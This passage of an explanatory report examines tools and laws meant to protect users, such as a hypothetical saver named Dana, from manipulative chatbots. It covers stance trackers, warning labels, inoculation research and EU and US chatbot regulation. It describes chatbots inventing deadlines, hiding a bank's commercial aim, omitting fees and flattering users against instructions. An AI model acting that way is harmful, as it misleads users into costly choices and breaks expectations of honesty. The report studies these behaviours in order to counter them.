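So far we have assumed that the tracker reports Dana's answers correctly. Psychologists have studied what happens when someone alters a record like this, and the results are worrying.

In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) asked 160 people in a park to rate their agreement with 12 moral statements on a clipboard. When participants turned back to the first page to discuss their answers, a hidden patch of glue had pulled away a slip of paper and exposed reversed versions of two statements. Someone who had agreed that the government should be forbidden to monitor everyone's email now appeared to have agreed that it should be permitted.

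Participants failed to correct about half of the reversals, and 69% of participants missed at least one. Three independent judges unanimously found that 53% then argued for the opposite of their original view at least once. People who said they had strong moral opinions were no better at noticing. Even when the original rating was at the end of the scale, participants missed nearly a third of the reversals. Researchers call this failure to notice *choice blindness*.

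It may be worse for opinions that people have only just formed. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 people to choose the better of two AI replies and then justify their choice, but sometimes swapped in the reply they had rejected before they justified it. Participants missed 91% of the 200 swaps. One had picked a sensible account of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the accuracy of the swapped-in reply, which described Lucifer as a planet.

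In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) tested whether a false record has lasting effects. In two experiments, a total of 372 participants rated 12 political statements on a tablet, and the software then moved two of each person's answers to the other side of the scale. Half of the participants only read out and confirmed the answers on the screen, while the others also had to explain them. Everyone could correct the answers, and they corrected about half of the false ones. Participants rated the statements again a few minutes later and after about a week. The table shows how far they had moved towards the false answer on a 100-point scale, with both experiments combined.

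| | Minutes later | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected the false answer, confirming only | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| Corrected the false answer, with explanation | 3.9 | 1.7 |
| Accepted the false answer, confirming only | 19.6 | 10.5 |
| Accepted the false answer, with explanation | 30.3 | 20.2 |

People who accept a false answer probably already cared less about the issue, so the last two rows exaggerate the effect on a typical user. When the people who corrected the false answers are included, which gives a fairer estimate, the answers moved opinions by about 12 or 13 points within minutes and by 5 to 7 points after a week. The immediate effect is about as large as that of the political chatbot in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's control group, even though the false answers came with no argument.

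Strandberg and colleagues conclude that explaining a false answer strengthens its effect, which is a concern for a tracker that asks users to explain themselves. The evidence is weaker than the table suggests. People who had to explain their answers also corrected slightly more of them, so those who still accepted the false ones may have been unusually unsure of their views. Among everyone who received a false answer, explaining had no statistically significant effect in either experiment.

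False records don't always change what people plan to do, either. Before a Swedish election, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013), in *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, altered people's survey answers to place them in the opposing political camp. People detected at most 22% of the changes, and their voting intentions shifted. Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, used a similar method in Argentina and found no shift in voting intentions. Their participants were also less confident in altered answers, even when they hadn't noticed the change.

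Still, a bank that controlled Dana's tracker could easily misuse it. It could record her starting point as 60, so that she seemed to have barely changed her mind, or tell her halfway through that she was already at 65. People are bad at remembering opinions they have since changed, so she would struggle to prove the record wrong. Keeping her own copy of each rating would help.

### When the record is right

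An accurate record can mislead Dana too. Her 30 may reflect only that she had never thought about inflation. If the chatbot had honestly explained it and she had moved to 50, a chart that made the change look suspicious could push her back towards a view she had good reason to drop.

*BeliefShift* (2026) proposes a way to test how AI systems keep track of users' opinions. It calls a change of mind "revision" if evidence caused it and "drift" if a model's repeated nudging did. A chart of a user's ratings can show that their opinion changed, but not which of the two caused it.

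The old rating could also act as an *anchor*, a starting value that pulls later judgments towards it. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer found that experts resisted an anchor better after listing arguments against it. A tracker could therefore ask Dana for arguments against both her old rating of 30 and her new rating of 65. Asking only for arguments against 65 would steer her back to 30.

Asking people too often what they have decided might itself do harm. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (Nepal, Soh and colleagues, 2027) analysed a trial in which people thought about their careers either with a GPT-4o chatbot or by filling in a form with nearly the same questions. The form asked for each decision once, but the chatbot asked again when people hesitated. People who used the chatbot ended up slightly more doubtful about their careers, and those it pressed most had the most doubts. People who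 were already undecided may have prompted more questions, so the pressing might not have caused the doubt. But a tracker that asks for a new rating after every reply could put users under similar pressure.

### A tracker worth testing

The evidence favours a more elaborate tool than a chart. Before the chat, Dana would rate the statement about investing, say how sure she was, and write down her reasons and what she wanted from an investment. She could also say she had no real opinion, so that the tracker wouldn't treat a guess as her considered view.

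Near the end, before asking for a new rating, the tracker would show her what she wrote earlier and list the arguments the chatbot had made since then. It should take the list from the transcript instead of asking her, because people who are asked what changed their minds tend to name whatever reason sounds sensible. Each argument would link to the reply it came from. Karny and colleagues' display already does something similar by scrolling the chat to the message where one of the chatbot's traits changed.

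Dana would then read or write the best case against investing most of her savings and the best case against leaving them where they are. She would do this before giving her new rating and seeing how far she had moved.

The bank's chatbot shouldn't supply the opposing case, because the bank would rather it didn't and because instructing it to may not work. The career chatbot that Nepal and colleagues studied was told to challenge people gently but almost never did, and it praised them in half of its messages despite instructions not to flatter them. A separate model or a consumer group's checklist would be a safer source. Beginners especially need one. Dana, for example, can't argue that a fund is expensive if she doesn't know that funds charge different fees.

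A trial could compare four versions of the chat window: a plain one, one with only the chart, one with only the opposing cases, and one with the full design. Half the people using each version would talk to a manipulative chatbot and half to an honest one, giving eight groups. Everyone would rate their opinion before and after the chat. An extra group that gave a rating only at the end would show whether rating an opinion beforehand itself has an effect.

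Because the tracker draws attention to the rating at the end of the chat, researchers could collect the rating again a week later, in a separate survey without the chart. Participants could also choose between a cheap fund and an expensive one for a real bonus payment.

Measuring discernment takes a lot of people. In the DISARM experiment, the standard deviation of belief shifts was about 24 points. Suppose researchers want an 80% chance of detecting that a tracker cuts manipulative influence by 5 points more than honest influence, using the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance:

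*people per group = 4 × 7.84 × 24² ÷ 5² ≈ 720*

The 4 comes from comparing four group averages, and the 7.84 comes from the chosen significance threshold and the chosen chance of detecting a real effect. Eight groups would need nearly 5,800 people. That is feasible, since Akbulut and colleagues recruited more than 10,000 for their manipulation experiments.

The group with only the opposing cases may be the most informative. If it does as well as the group with the full design, designers could leave out the chart, which would also remove the risk that somebody falsifies the record.

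## Do the tools also weaken good advice, and do they wear off?

A warning that helps Dana resist her bank's sales pitch might also lead her to reject sound advice from somebody else. Most experiments on chatbot warnings couldn't detect this side effect because they had no honest chatbot for comparison. The best evidence comes from research on false news and from an experiment in which the chatbot corrected people's mistakes.

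Both suggest that the tools do weaken good advice, though how much depends on the warning. The tools can also make people too trusting of anything that isn't flagged. Researchers know very little about how people respond to a chatbot warning once they have seen it many times.

### Warning people about a chatbot that is right

For *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one economic belief that conflicts with the consensus among academic economists, for example that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. ChatGPT, running on GPT-4.1, then argued for the economists' view over three rounds, with instructions to be as persuasive as possible without deceiving anyone or making up evidence.

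Before the chat, one group saw a blank screen. A second read an even-handed notice that AI systems can be biased. A third read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards sources favoured by the party they opposed. The fourth read a similar warning that added facts about Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and showed a photograph of him with a politician from that party.

| Warning before the chat | Fall in agreement with the mistaken belief (0–4 scale) | Share of the correction lost |
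|---|---|---|
| None | 1.20 | – |
| Training data favours the other party | 0.93 | 23% |
| Similar warning, plus Altman's politics | 0.86 | 28% |

The 28% figure has a 95% confidence interval of 16% to 40%. Among people who had strongly held the mistaken belief, the share who gave it up completely fell from 34% to 22%. Both partisan warnings reduced the correction significantly more than the even-handed notice did, so people seem to have reacted to the suggestion that ChatGPT was on the other political side.

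People who saw the strongest warning also wrote more and argued more. Arguing back seemed to protect people in the UK experiment on political chatbots, but here it helped them hold on to a mistake. Those who saw the strongest warning also ended up trusting AI slightly less in general and were less willing to let it challenge their opinions again, so the warning could make them miss good information in later conversations too.

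Some of this caution was reasonable, because the chatbot was trying to persuade people without telling them, and economists' consensus views can be wrong. People also kept most of the correction.

Still, the experiment shows how someone could misuse warnings to turn people against a chatbot. DiGiuseppe and Robison used only real photographs and true information about Altman. Republicans read that he had donated $200,000 to help re-elect Joe Biden, while Democrats read that he had given $1 million to Donald Trump's inaugural fund. The researchers made the same chatbot look hostile to both sides by choosing which facts to show each group.

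Dana's bank could do something similar. Suppose she asks a consumer group's chatbot about the fund, and it tells her about the fee. The bank could warn her, perhaps truthfully, that the group campaigns against banks. It wouldn't have to dispute the fee or even run a chatbot. If users get used to warnings about hidden aims, a false or one-sided warning will be easier to pass off as genuine.

### What labels do to true news

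Warning labels on specific false stories have worked well in studies. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Online Fact-Checker Labels Work* (2024) summarises 21 experiments by Cameron Martel and David Rand, in which 14,133 Americans judged true and false news posts. Fact-checkers' warnings reduced belief in the labelled false posts by 27.6% and willingness to share them by 24.6%. Among people who distrusted fact-checkers, the reductions were 12.9% and 16.7%. In an earlier review, *Misinformation warning labels are widely effective* (2023), Martel and Rand also concluded that labels generally work across party lines.

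The result for distrustful people is encouraging. A warning may prompt them to look at the headline again and find their own reasons to doubt it, so Dana might benefit from a flag even if she distrusts whoever made the tool. Explaining a flag also helps a little. In *Community notes increase trust in fact-checking on social media*, notes that explained why a post was misleading received an average trust rating of 0.63 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.59 for expert flags without an explanation.

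But these labels marked stories that fact-checkers had found to be false, so anyone who trusted the labels was right to disbelieve the stories. A chatbot flag reading "time pressure", by contrast, doesn't show that the advice is wrong, and even a fairly accurate detector raises mostly false alarms when manipulation is rare.

General warnings have a worse record. After Clayton and colleagues (2020) gave people a general warning about misleading information on social media, people believed both true and false headlines less, according to Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023) in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*.

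*Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (Hoes, Aitken and colleagues, 2024) reports much the same result from 6,127 people in the US, Poland and Hong Kong. Participants saw a fact-check, tips for spotting false news, or news coverage of misinformation, and then judged several true and false claims. These interventions generally reduced belief in both kinds of claim in the US and Poland, but none had a significant effect in Hong Kong. The study also tested a version of each intervention redesigned to avoid adding scepticism, for instance by replacing tips on spotting fake news with tips on spotting bias, but the new versions did hardly any better. Fact-checks address specific claims, so making a warning specific may not be enough to stop it from reducing belief in true claims.

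People may not need more scepticism about news. Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Belief in & interventions against misinformation*, combined results from 67 papers and found that people distinguish true from false news rather well. When they make mistakes, they more often doubt true stories than believe false ones.

Chatbots could be different, because if people generally trust them too much, some extra doubt would be worth having even if it applied to good advice as well as bad. In Vicente and Matute's third experiment, people copied about a third of an AI's mistakes even though they could see the right answer.

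### Better judgement or just more doubt?

Inoculation teaches people about manipulative tactics before they encounter them, usually by having them practise on weakened examples. The best-known version is *Bad News*, a free online game in which players try to win followers by spreading misinformation. They learn six techniques, such as impersonating people and using emotional language.

Players usually become less likely to believe false headlines. That could mean they have become better at recognising false headlines, or that they now disbelieve more headlines of every kind. *Signal detection theory*, which grew out of wartime research on radar operators, separates the two:

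*discrimination = z(share of true headlines believed) − z(share of false headlines believed)*

*caution = −½ × [z(share of true headlines believed) + z(share of false headlines believed)]*

Here *z* converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. The table shows how two imaginary training courses might affect someone.

| | True headlines believed | False headlines believed | Discrimination | Caution |
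|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 69% | 31% | 1.0 | 0 |
| After course A | 50% | 16% | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| After course B | 84% | 16% | 2.0 | 0 |

Course A makes the person more suspicious of everything, while course B improves their judgement. Both halve belief in false headlines, so they would look equally good in a study that tested only false headlines.

Modirrousta-Galian and Higham reanalysed five studies of *Bad News* and a similar game, using a version of this method for rating scales. When the true and false headlines were comparable, the games had the same effect as course A. Players rated all news as less reliable and were no better at telling true from false.

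One large study in India found that discrimination clearly improved after people played *Bad News*. But everyone judged one set of headlines before the game and a different set afterwards, and the second set might have been easier. *Re-examining the bad news game* (Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2025) repeated the test with 150 people of Indian nationality and swapped the two sets for half of them. The game changed neither discrimination nor caution.

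The largest analysis reaches the opposite conclusion. *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants and found that both games and videos helped people tell reliable from unreliable information without making them more cautious overall. If that is right, inoculation has the selective effect that a good influence tool should have.

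Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, points out that the 33 experiments come from one extended research group, so a shared flaw could affect the whole result. For example, the false headlines might have contained unrealistically obvious signs of manipulation. Another analysis, *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion*, pooled 30 experiments with 30,530 participants and found instead that inoculation and media literacy training made people stricter about what they believed but no better at telling true information from false. Paying people for correct answers did make them better at this, which suggests that some mistakes came from a lack of effort.

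*Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, points out that the design of these studies could partly explain the added caution. Seabrooke and colleagues, for example, used the Indian study's sets of six false headlines and two true ones. People who see that much false news in a test may sensibly become more suspicious.

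The dispute is still open, and neither pooled analysis is decisive. But the tools seem unlikely to make users much better at telling good advice from bad, since several separate studies would probably have found an improvement that large.

Reminding people that honest messages use the same tactics might help limit how much the tools weaken good advice. Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, taught some of their 749 American participants about common persuasion strategies, such as appeals to fear and authority. The full lesson included a reminder that using a strategy doesn't make a claim false. Belief in true claims stayed the same. The gap between people's ratings of true and false claims grew by 0.23 points on a seven-point scale, which wasn't statistically significant, but it grew by a statistically significant 0.42 points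 for claims about unfamiliar topics.

People who learned the strategies without the reminder didn't lose belief in true claims either, so the reminder may have been unnecessary for them. It mattered more when Guo and colleagues taught the strategies to an AI judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash. With the strategies alone, its ratings of true claims fell and it became worse at separating true claims from false ones. With the reminder added, it separated them much better than it had without any lesson. This result is relevant to software that gives a language model a list of tactics and asks it to flag replies.

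Training can make people considerably better at judging messages when they have something definite to compare them with. In *Boosting people's ability to detect microtargeted advertising* (2021), Lorenz-Spreen, Geers and colleagues asked women in the UK which advertisements were aimed at their own personality type. Those who had first completed a short extraversion questionnaire and seen their score were right 90% of the time, compared with 64% for the others. The improvement remained after the researchers accounted for how readily people called any advertisement targeted. Reading a description of extraversion alone didn't help. But recognising a tailored advertisement doesn't necessarily help people resist it. Carrella and colleagues' pop-ups, which pointed out tailored advertisements, did little to reduce their appeal.

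### What people assume when there is no flag

Suppose a tool checks Dana's chat and flags only the reply about Friday. She may reasonably conclude that the other replies are fine.

In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) found that people draw this kind of conclusion about news. In their first experiment, 5,271 Americans judged 12 true and 12 false headlines. For some participants, half of the false headlines carried a tag reading "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers". The tags modestly reduced belief in those headlines, but participants who saw them rated the untagged headlines, some of which were false, as more accurate than participants who saw no tags did.

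This can happen even when readers reason correctly. An untagged headline may never have been checked, but it may also have passed a check, so the missing tag is some evidence that the headline is true. True headlines also gained credibility, which is a benefit.

Problems arise when people misjudge what a tool can detect. Suppose Dana thinks that 20 of every 100 chatbot replies are manipulative, and that her tool catches 80% of those and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. She would expect 76 of the 100 replies to be unflagged, including 4 manipulative ones, so she would think an unflagged reply had only about a 5% chance of being manipulative.

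But if all 20 manipulative replies work by leaving out the fee, and the tool can't detect omissions, it flags none of them. Then 20 of the 92 unflagged replies, or 22%, are manipulative. The missing flag gives Dana no reason to be less suspicious, yet her suspicion has fallen by three quarters. False reassurance is therefore greatest for the kinds of manipulation that the tool misses most.

In a second experiment, with 1,568 people, Pennycook and colleagues also put "TRUE" tags on some of the true news headlines, which made it clear that an untagged headline hadn't been checked. The implied truth effect on people's willingness to share headlines disappeared. A chatbot tool would struggle to do the same, because certifying a reply as free of manipulation requires knowing what the reply leaves out. The tool could at least list what it doesn't check, such as whether the reply omits drawbacks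 or alternatives, though this is untested.

A warning can also make the chatbot seem more honest. In *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) asked 52 people to rate short passages of advice, some with a disclaimer. One participant said the disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limitations, which increased their confidence in it. A single comment from a small exploratory study shows only that this reaction is possible. A bank might still find it useful to have its chatbot admit to small faults, since customers might then trust it more.

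### Staying to argue

A tool that makes people feel protected might encourage them to keep talking to a manipulative chatbot when the safest response is often to leave.

Warnings may lead some people to stay and argue with the chatbot. In the UK experiment, people who saw the full notice stayed in the chat slightly longer than people who saw none, and DiGiuseppe and Robison's most strongly warned participants wrote more. Both groups were still less persuaded, so staying to argue didn't cancel out the warning's effect. But participants couldn't leave straight away, so neither experiment shows whether leaving would have protected them better.

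The larger risk is that people will come back more often, though the evidence so far suggests they may come back less. If a tool halves the influence of each conversation but its users have twice as many, the total influence stays about the same, on the crude assumption that the effects add up. Ibrahim and colleagues' flattery warnings slightly reduced people's stated likelihood of using the chatbot again, and the partisan warnings made people less willing to repeat the exercise. But people reported these intentions after a single chat, and those who depend on a companion chatbot may behave differently. An experiment could measure this by letting people leave whenever they liked without losing pay, then recording whether they returned.

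### When a warning becomes familiar

Warnings can wear off because people forget them. When Hoes and colleagues questioned their American participants again after a week, all the effects had disappeared, including the added scepticism about true claims. The effect of inoculation can also fade as people forget it, according to research cited in *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026).

Users are less likely to forget a warning that a tool repeats in every chat. But the more often they see it, the less they notice it, an effect called habituation.

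Browser warnings show that people don't inevitably ignore what they see often. In *Alice in Warningland* (2013), Akhawe and Felt studied more than 25 million security warnings in Chrome and Firefox. Users continued past about a tenth of Firefox's malware and phishing warnings and about a quarter of Chrome's, but they continued past 70% of Chrome's warnings about problems with a site's encryption. Those warnings often appear on harmless sites, so users may have learned to disregard them, although design differences could also explain part of the gap.

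In *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), Vance, Jenkins and colleagues used brain scans and eye tracking to measure the same people's attention to repeated warnings over five days. Attention declined with repetition and partly recovered overnight. It declined more slowly when the warnings kept changing in appearance. The researchers then ran a three-week field experiment in which people saw permission warnings as they installed apps on their phones. People heeded the warnings less as the weeks passed, but those whose warnings changed in appearance still heeded them more than others did.

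A chatbot tool could vary its warnings in the same way, or interrupt people less often. DISARM already stops interrupting after its first notice. But a new colour or layout only helps people notice a warning. If most of the flags Dana checks are false alarms, she has a good reason to stop reading them, however they look.

None of the chatbot experiments on notices, flags or summaries showed people the same warning over weeks of ordinary use. DiGiuseppe and Robison list repeated real-world use among the topics for future research. Poonsiriwong and colleagues' watchdog raised about 13 flags per person, but all in a single session.

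Todkar reports signs of "banner blindness" because a disclaimer at the top of AI-related advice received an average influence rating of 3.11 out of 5. But passages with no disclaimer received 3.12 on the same question. People were rating the influence of something that wasn't there, so the question can't have measured attention to disclaimers very well. The study also didn't compare people's first exposure to a disclaimer with later ones.

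A proper test of whether a warning wears off would have people use a chatbot for everyday questions for a month, with the same warning above every chat. Some would encounter a manipulative chatbot in the first week and others in the fourth, and a comparison group would use the same chatbots without the warning. If the warning reduced the manipulative chatbot's influence by half in the first week but only by a tenth in the fourth, most of its protection would have worn off.

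## Who would run such a tool, and what does the law require?

A tool that warns Dana about her bank's chatbot could come from the company that supplies the AI model, from an independent developer or from the bank itself. The supplier and the bank can learn the most about the chatbot's purpose, but they also have the most to lose by telling her.

The law has done little to change this. The EU makes companies tell people when they are talking to an AI, and California and New York restrict how chatbots interact with children. None of the laws described below requires a company to disclose what its chatbot has been instructed to make people believe or buy.

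### What each operator could see

| Who runs the tool | What they can see | What they lose by warning Dana | Who could check the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI supplier | Usually the bank's instructions, the model's activations and the text | Business from the bank | An auditor with access to the supplier's systems |
| Independent developer | The text in Dana's browser | Little, unless the developer has a stake in her choice | Anyone who installs the tool |
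| Bank that publishes its instructions | The instructions and the reasons for them | Sales and reputation | An auditor or the AI supplier |

If the bank rents its model from an AI company, the bank's hidden instructions to the model pass through that company's servers. The company could check them for an instruction to favour one fund, which is much easier than inferring one from a few remarks about inflation. But the company's customer is the bank, not Dana. If it warned savers about its clients, those clients would have a good reason to switch suppliers or run a downloaded model on their own computers.

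A company that offers a chatbot directly to the public would be warning people about its own product, which might put some of them off, as Ibrahim and colleagues' flattery warnings did. The company might accept that loss to earn trust or avoid lawsuits. But outsiders would struggle to tell how strict its tool was, because the company could halve the number of flags by changing a threshold that only it can see.

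An independent add-on, such as a browser extension that passes the chat to a second AI, doesn't depend on the bank for business. But it can read only the text, so it would miss the fee and raise many false alarms. Somebody also has to pay for it, and a developer who earns commission from rival funds could profit from every false alarm about the bank's fund.

A consumer group could learn about the bank's aim without reading anybody's chats. It could pose as 200 savers with different ages, incomes and debts, and ask the chatbot whether to invest. If the chatbot recommended the bank's fund to 190 of them, including people who would do better to pay off a credit card, that would be good evidence of a slant, even if each transcript looked harmless. The group could then publish a warning about the chatbot. It would have to repeat the test regularly, since the bank can change the chatbot's instructions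 at any time.

The bank knows what it told the chatbot to do, so it doesn't need a detector. But it is unlikely to publish those instructions voluntarily, given how much influence it could lose. Competition might help a little, because a bank with nothing to hide could publish its instructions, and customers might then distrust banks that didn't. However, few people choose a bank based on its chatbot's instructions.

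Somebody would also have to check that the published instructions match what the bank sends to the model. The AI supplier could do this. But a chatbot can have a slant that its instructions don't mention. The bank could tell it to recommend the best fund in the catalogue, then put only the bank's own funds in the catalogue. Dana would then never hear about a cheaper fund from another company, even though the published instructions were accurate.

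### How the tool's wording can steer people

Whoever runs the tool also chooses its words. A tag under the reply about Friday could read "manipulation" or "check whether this deadline is real". With the first, the operator would be accusing the bank of something that software can't establish from the text alone. The second avoids that accusation and gives Dana something to do.

Stance tracking involves less obvious choices. If Dana rates the statement that she should move most of her savings into investments, her ratings will reflect the chatbot's sound points about inflation, but they won't show whether she has come to prefer the bank's fund to others. A bank that ran its own tracker could pick a statement on which customers' ratings rarely change. The colours matter too, because a chart that turns red as her rating rises implies that she should lower it.

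### What a record of changing opinions gives away

A tracker that kept Dana's ratings for several months would show what she thought about money, vaccines or an election, how sure she was, and when she changed her mind. If the operator stored the ratings with the chats, the record would also suggest which arguments worked on her, which advertisers usually have to guess from people's clicks.

The bank could use such a record to plan its next offer. An employer, an insurer or the other side in a divorce might want it too. EU data protection law gives extra protection to information about people's political opinions, religious beliefs and health. A record suggesting that compliments make someone take more risks with her savings might not get that extra protection.

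The simplest protection is to keep the ratings on Dana's own device, hide them from the chatbot and delete them when the chat ends. An add-on could do this, provided it doesn't send the conversation to a second AI on somebody else's server. A model small enough to run on her phone would avoid that problem but would probably be worse at detecting tactics. Deleting the ratings would also stop the tracker from showing changes that take months, such as growing dependence on a companion chatbot.

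### What EU law requires

Dana lives in the UK, which has left the EU, so suppose that her bank offers the same chatbot to customers in Ireland.

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required companies that provide chatbots to design them so that people know they are dealing with an AI. There is an exception when this is obvious to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect", according to Eduverse's *Transparency obligations for certain AI systems*. A bank's customer who clicks on a button marked "AI assistant" presumably finds it obvious, so the bank might not need a notice. Companies that break the Act's transparency rules risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard.

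The European Commission's press release *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026) describes these duties as a way of "reducing the risk of deception and manipulation". The duties may well prevent deception about who is talking, but the AI label in the UK experiment did not measurably reduce the chatbot's influence.

Article 5 of the Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. It covers systems that have this effect even if they weren't built to. The law firm Reed Smith says formal enforcement of the Act's existing bans begins on 2 August 2026.

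A made-up deadline is deceptive, but a high fee is less clearly a significant harm. Suppose the bank's fund charges 1.5% a year and a similar fund charges 0.2%. A customer who invests €9,000 would pay about €117 more in the first year. If both funds grow by 5% a year before fees, she would be about €5,000 worse off after 20 years. A regulator would also have to show that she would have decided differently without the deadline, which is hard to prove for one person. Even a successful case would come too late to inform her choice.

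The EU's political advertising law, Regulation 2024/900, comes closer to requiring disclosure of an aim. Political advertisements must carry a label and name their sponsor. Advertisers who use personal data to decide who sees an advertisement must also explain their main criteria and the reasoning behind them. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr say the regulation doesn't govern AI chatbots, but they suggest it as a better model for regulating persuasive chatbots than rules about labelling AI content. They would keep the AI label and also require disclosure of the chatbot's intent and instructions. The existing regulation requires less than that, since people can learn from a sponsor's name who paid for a message but not what methods the sponsor ordered.

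### What California and New York require

The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), better known as SB 243, covers chatbots that can meet people's social needs and sustain a relationship with them. Companies must disclose that a chatbot isn't human if a reasonable person might think it is. If they know that a user is a minor, they must always disclose that the chatbot isn't human and remind the child at least every three hours to take a break. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, an early draft included three-hour reminders for all users and limits on encouraging people to chat more, but the final law includes neither.

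Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119 in September 2026. It deletes SB 243's special rules for minors, including the three-hour break reminder (GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026). The duties that replace them start on 1 July 2027, but most new California laws take effect on 1 January, so companies may not have to remind children to take breaks for six months.

From July, companies that let children use companion chatbots must take reasonable measures to stop the chatbots from giving "excessive praise or flattery", claiming to be human, or asking for money to keep the relationship going. They must also label any advertising that children see. One of the advertising clauses exempts product recommendations that a child explicitly asks for, so it might not cover a slanted answer to a direct question.

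SB 1119 also requires companies to test the design of their safety controls with children and parents every two years, with the first test due by the start of 2028. The companies must check whether people can find and use the controls, but not whether the controls reduce the chatbot's influence. Like most of the new duties, this one protects only children, though adults still get SB 243's notice that a chatbot isn't human.

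New York already required companion chatbots to remind users every three hours that they weren't talking to a human (WSHU, 2025). On 28 October 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul signed a stricter law for children, S9051B, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The law (New York State Senate, *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors*, 2026) applies to most chatbots that give ongoing, adaptive responses. For users under 18, it bans features including flattery, emotional appeals and replies framed as the chatbot's personal opinions. Companies must check that users are adults before offering them these features. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $25,000 per violation.

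The New York law could also restrict stance tracking. It bars a chatbot from using personal matters that a child mentioned more than 12 hours ago or in an earlier session. If a child's opinions count as personal matters, the company's chatbot couldn't show a 16-year-old how her views had changed since last week. The rule might not cover a separate add-on.

Neither state's law would do much about a chatbot like Dana's, even if she were 17 and lived in that state. California's definition of a companion chatbot excludes chatbots that only provide customer service. In *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, the Business Council of New York State objected that an earlier draft of the New York bill would cover customer service bots and shopping assistants. The final law exempts chatbots that provide only customer service or information about a company's products, as long as they can't discuss anything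 else. These exemptions make sense in laws about companionship, but a bank's sales chatbot is an obvious place for a hidden commercial aim.

General consumer law may fill some of the gap. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) reports that eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that its chatbot had harmed children and deceived adults in violation of state consumer protection laws. A bank that invented a deadline could face a similar complaint, but probably only after customers had moved their money.

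### Should companies have to disclose a chatbot's aim?

The best argument for a legal duty to disclose is that the bank knows its aim and has good reason to hide it, while everyone else has to guess. Publishing the aim could also protect customers who never read it. Journalists and consumer groups could compare it with the chatbot's behaviour, and a regulator could punish a false statement more easily than it could prove manipulation in a particular chat. For this to work, the disclosure would have to be binding and open to audit, as Rauchfleisch and Jungherr recommend.

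One objection is that "aim" is hard to define. A bank's instructions to its chatbot might run to thousands of words and include being friendly, mentioning the bank's app and avoiding discussion of competitors. Lawyers could dispute which of these are aims. Sycophancy is even harder to classify, because it can come from training without anyone having asked for it.

A narrower duty would be easier to enforce. It could apply when the company earns more if users choose a particular option, or when it has told the chatbot to favour a position or hide something. That would cover Dana's bank, even if the bank used the catalogue trick, but it wouldn't cover flattery the company didn't intend.

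Companies may also object that their instructions are trade secrets, or that publishing them would help people get round safety rules. SB 1119 offers a possible compromise, although its audits are about child safety. An outside auditor can see all the documents needed for the audit, but the company can restrict note-taking and copying. The company publishes only a high-level summary, and the attorney general can obtain the full report for cause, with trade secrets redacted. Something similar could work for disclosing a chatbot's aims. Dana needs only a sentence telling her that the chatbot favours the bank's own fund and won't say so, and an auditor could check that sentence against the full instructions. However, the notice in the UK experiment quoted the real instructions, so a one-sentence version might work less well.

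Too many notices could also make people stop reading them. Nearly every company wants its chatbot to help sell something, so even the narrower duty could put a notice above most commercial chats. Regulators could require a prominent notice only when a chatbot gives advice on topics like money or health, and let other companies publish their aims on a web page. Fewer people would see those pages, but journalists and researchers could still read them.

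Disclosure can also hinder worthwhile persuasion. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out that governments might want to use chatbots to inform people and build support during a crisis. If a health department's chatbot had to disclose that it was encouraging vaccination, some people might reject good advice and think worse of the department. That is a real drawback, but a government that hides its aim risks a worse reaction when people find out.

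The most serious objection is that companies should fix the chatbot instead of warning people about it. Ibrahim and colleagues favour this approach to sycophancy, and lawmakers seem to be moving in the same direction. The text of New York's S9051B bans flattery and doesn't require a warning label, though Ibrahim and colleagues cite it as an example of legislation considering such labels. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit that works on data protection, told Levy that states are moving beyond basic disclosures to regulating how chatbots work.

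Rules about behaviour can be vague too. Gluck said that New York's broad categories raise questions about "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". A chatbot that tells a nervous 15-year-old her essay is good may be flattering her or giving an honest opinion. Researchers have trouble agreeing on which tactic a reply contains, and judges would probably find it no easier.

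Some rules about behaviour are easier to check. A regulator could require any chatbot that recommends an investment to state the investment's yearly cost in the same reply, then search the transcripts for recommendations that omit it. This rule would help Dana even if she ignored every notice. But no regulator can list in advance every fact a chatbot might leave out, so there is still a good case for making the bank disclose its aim.
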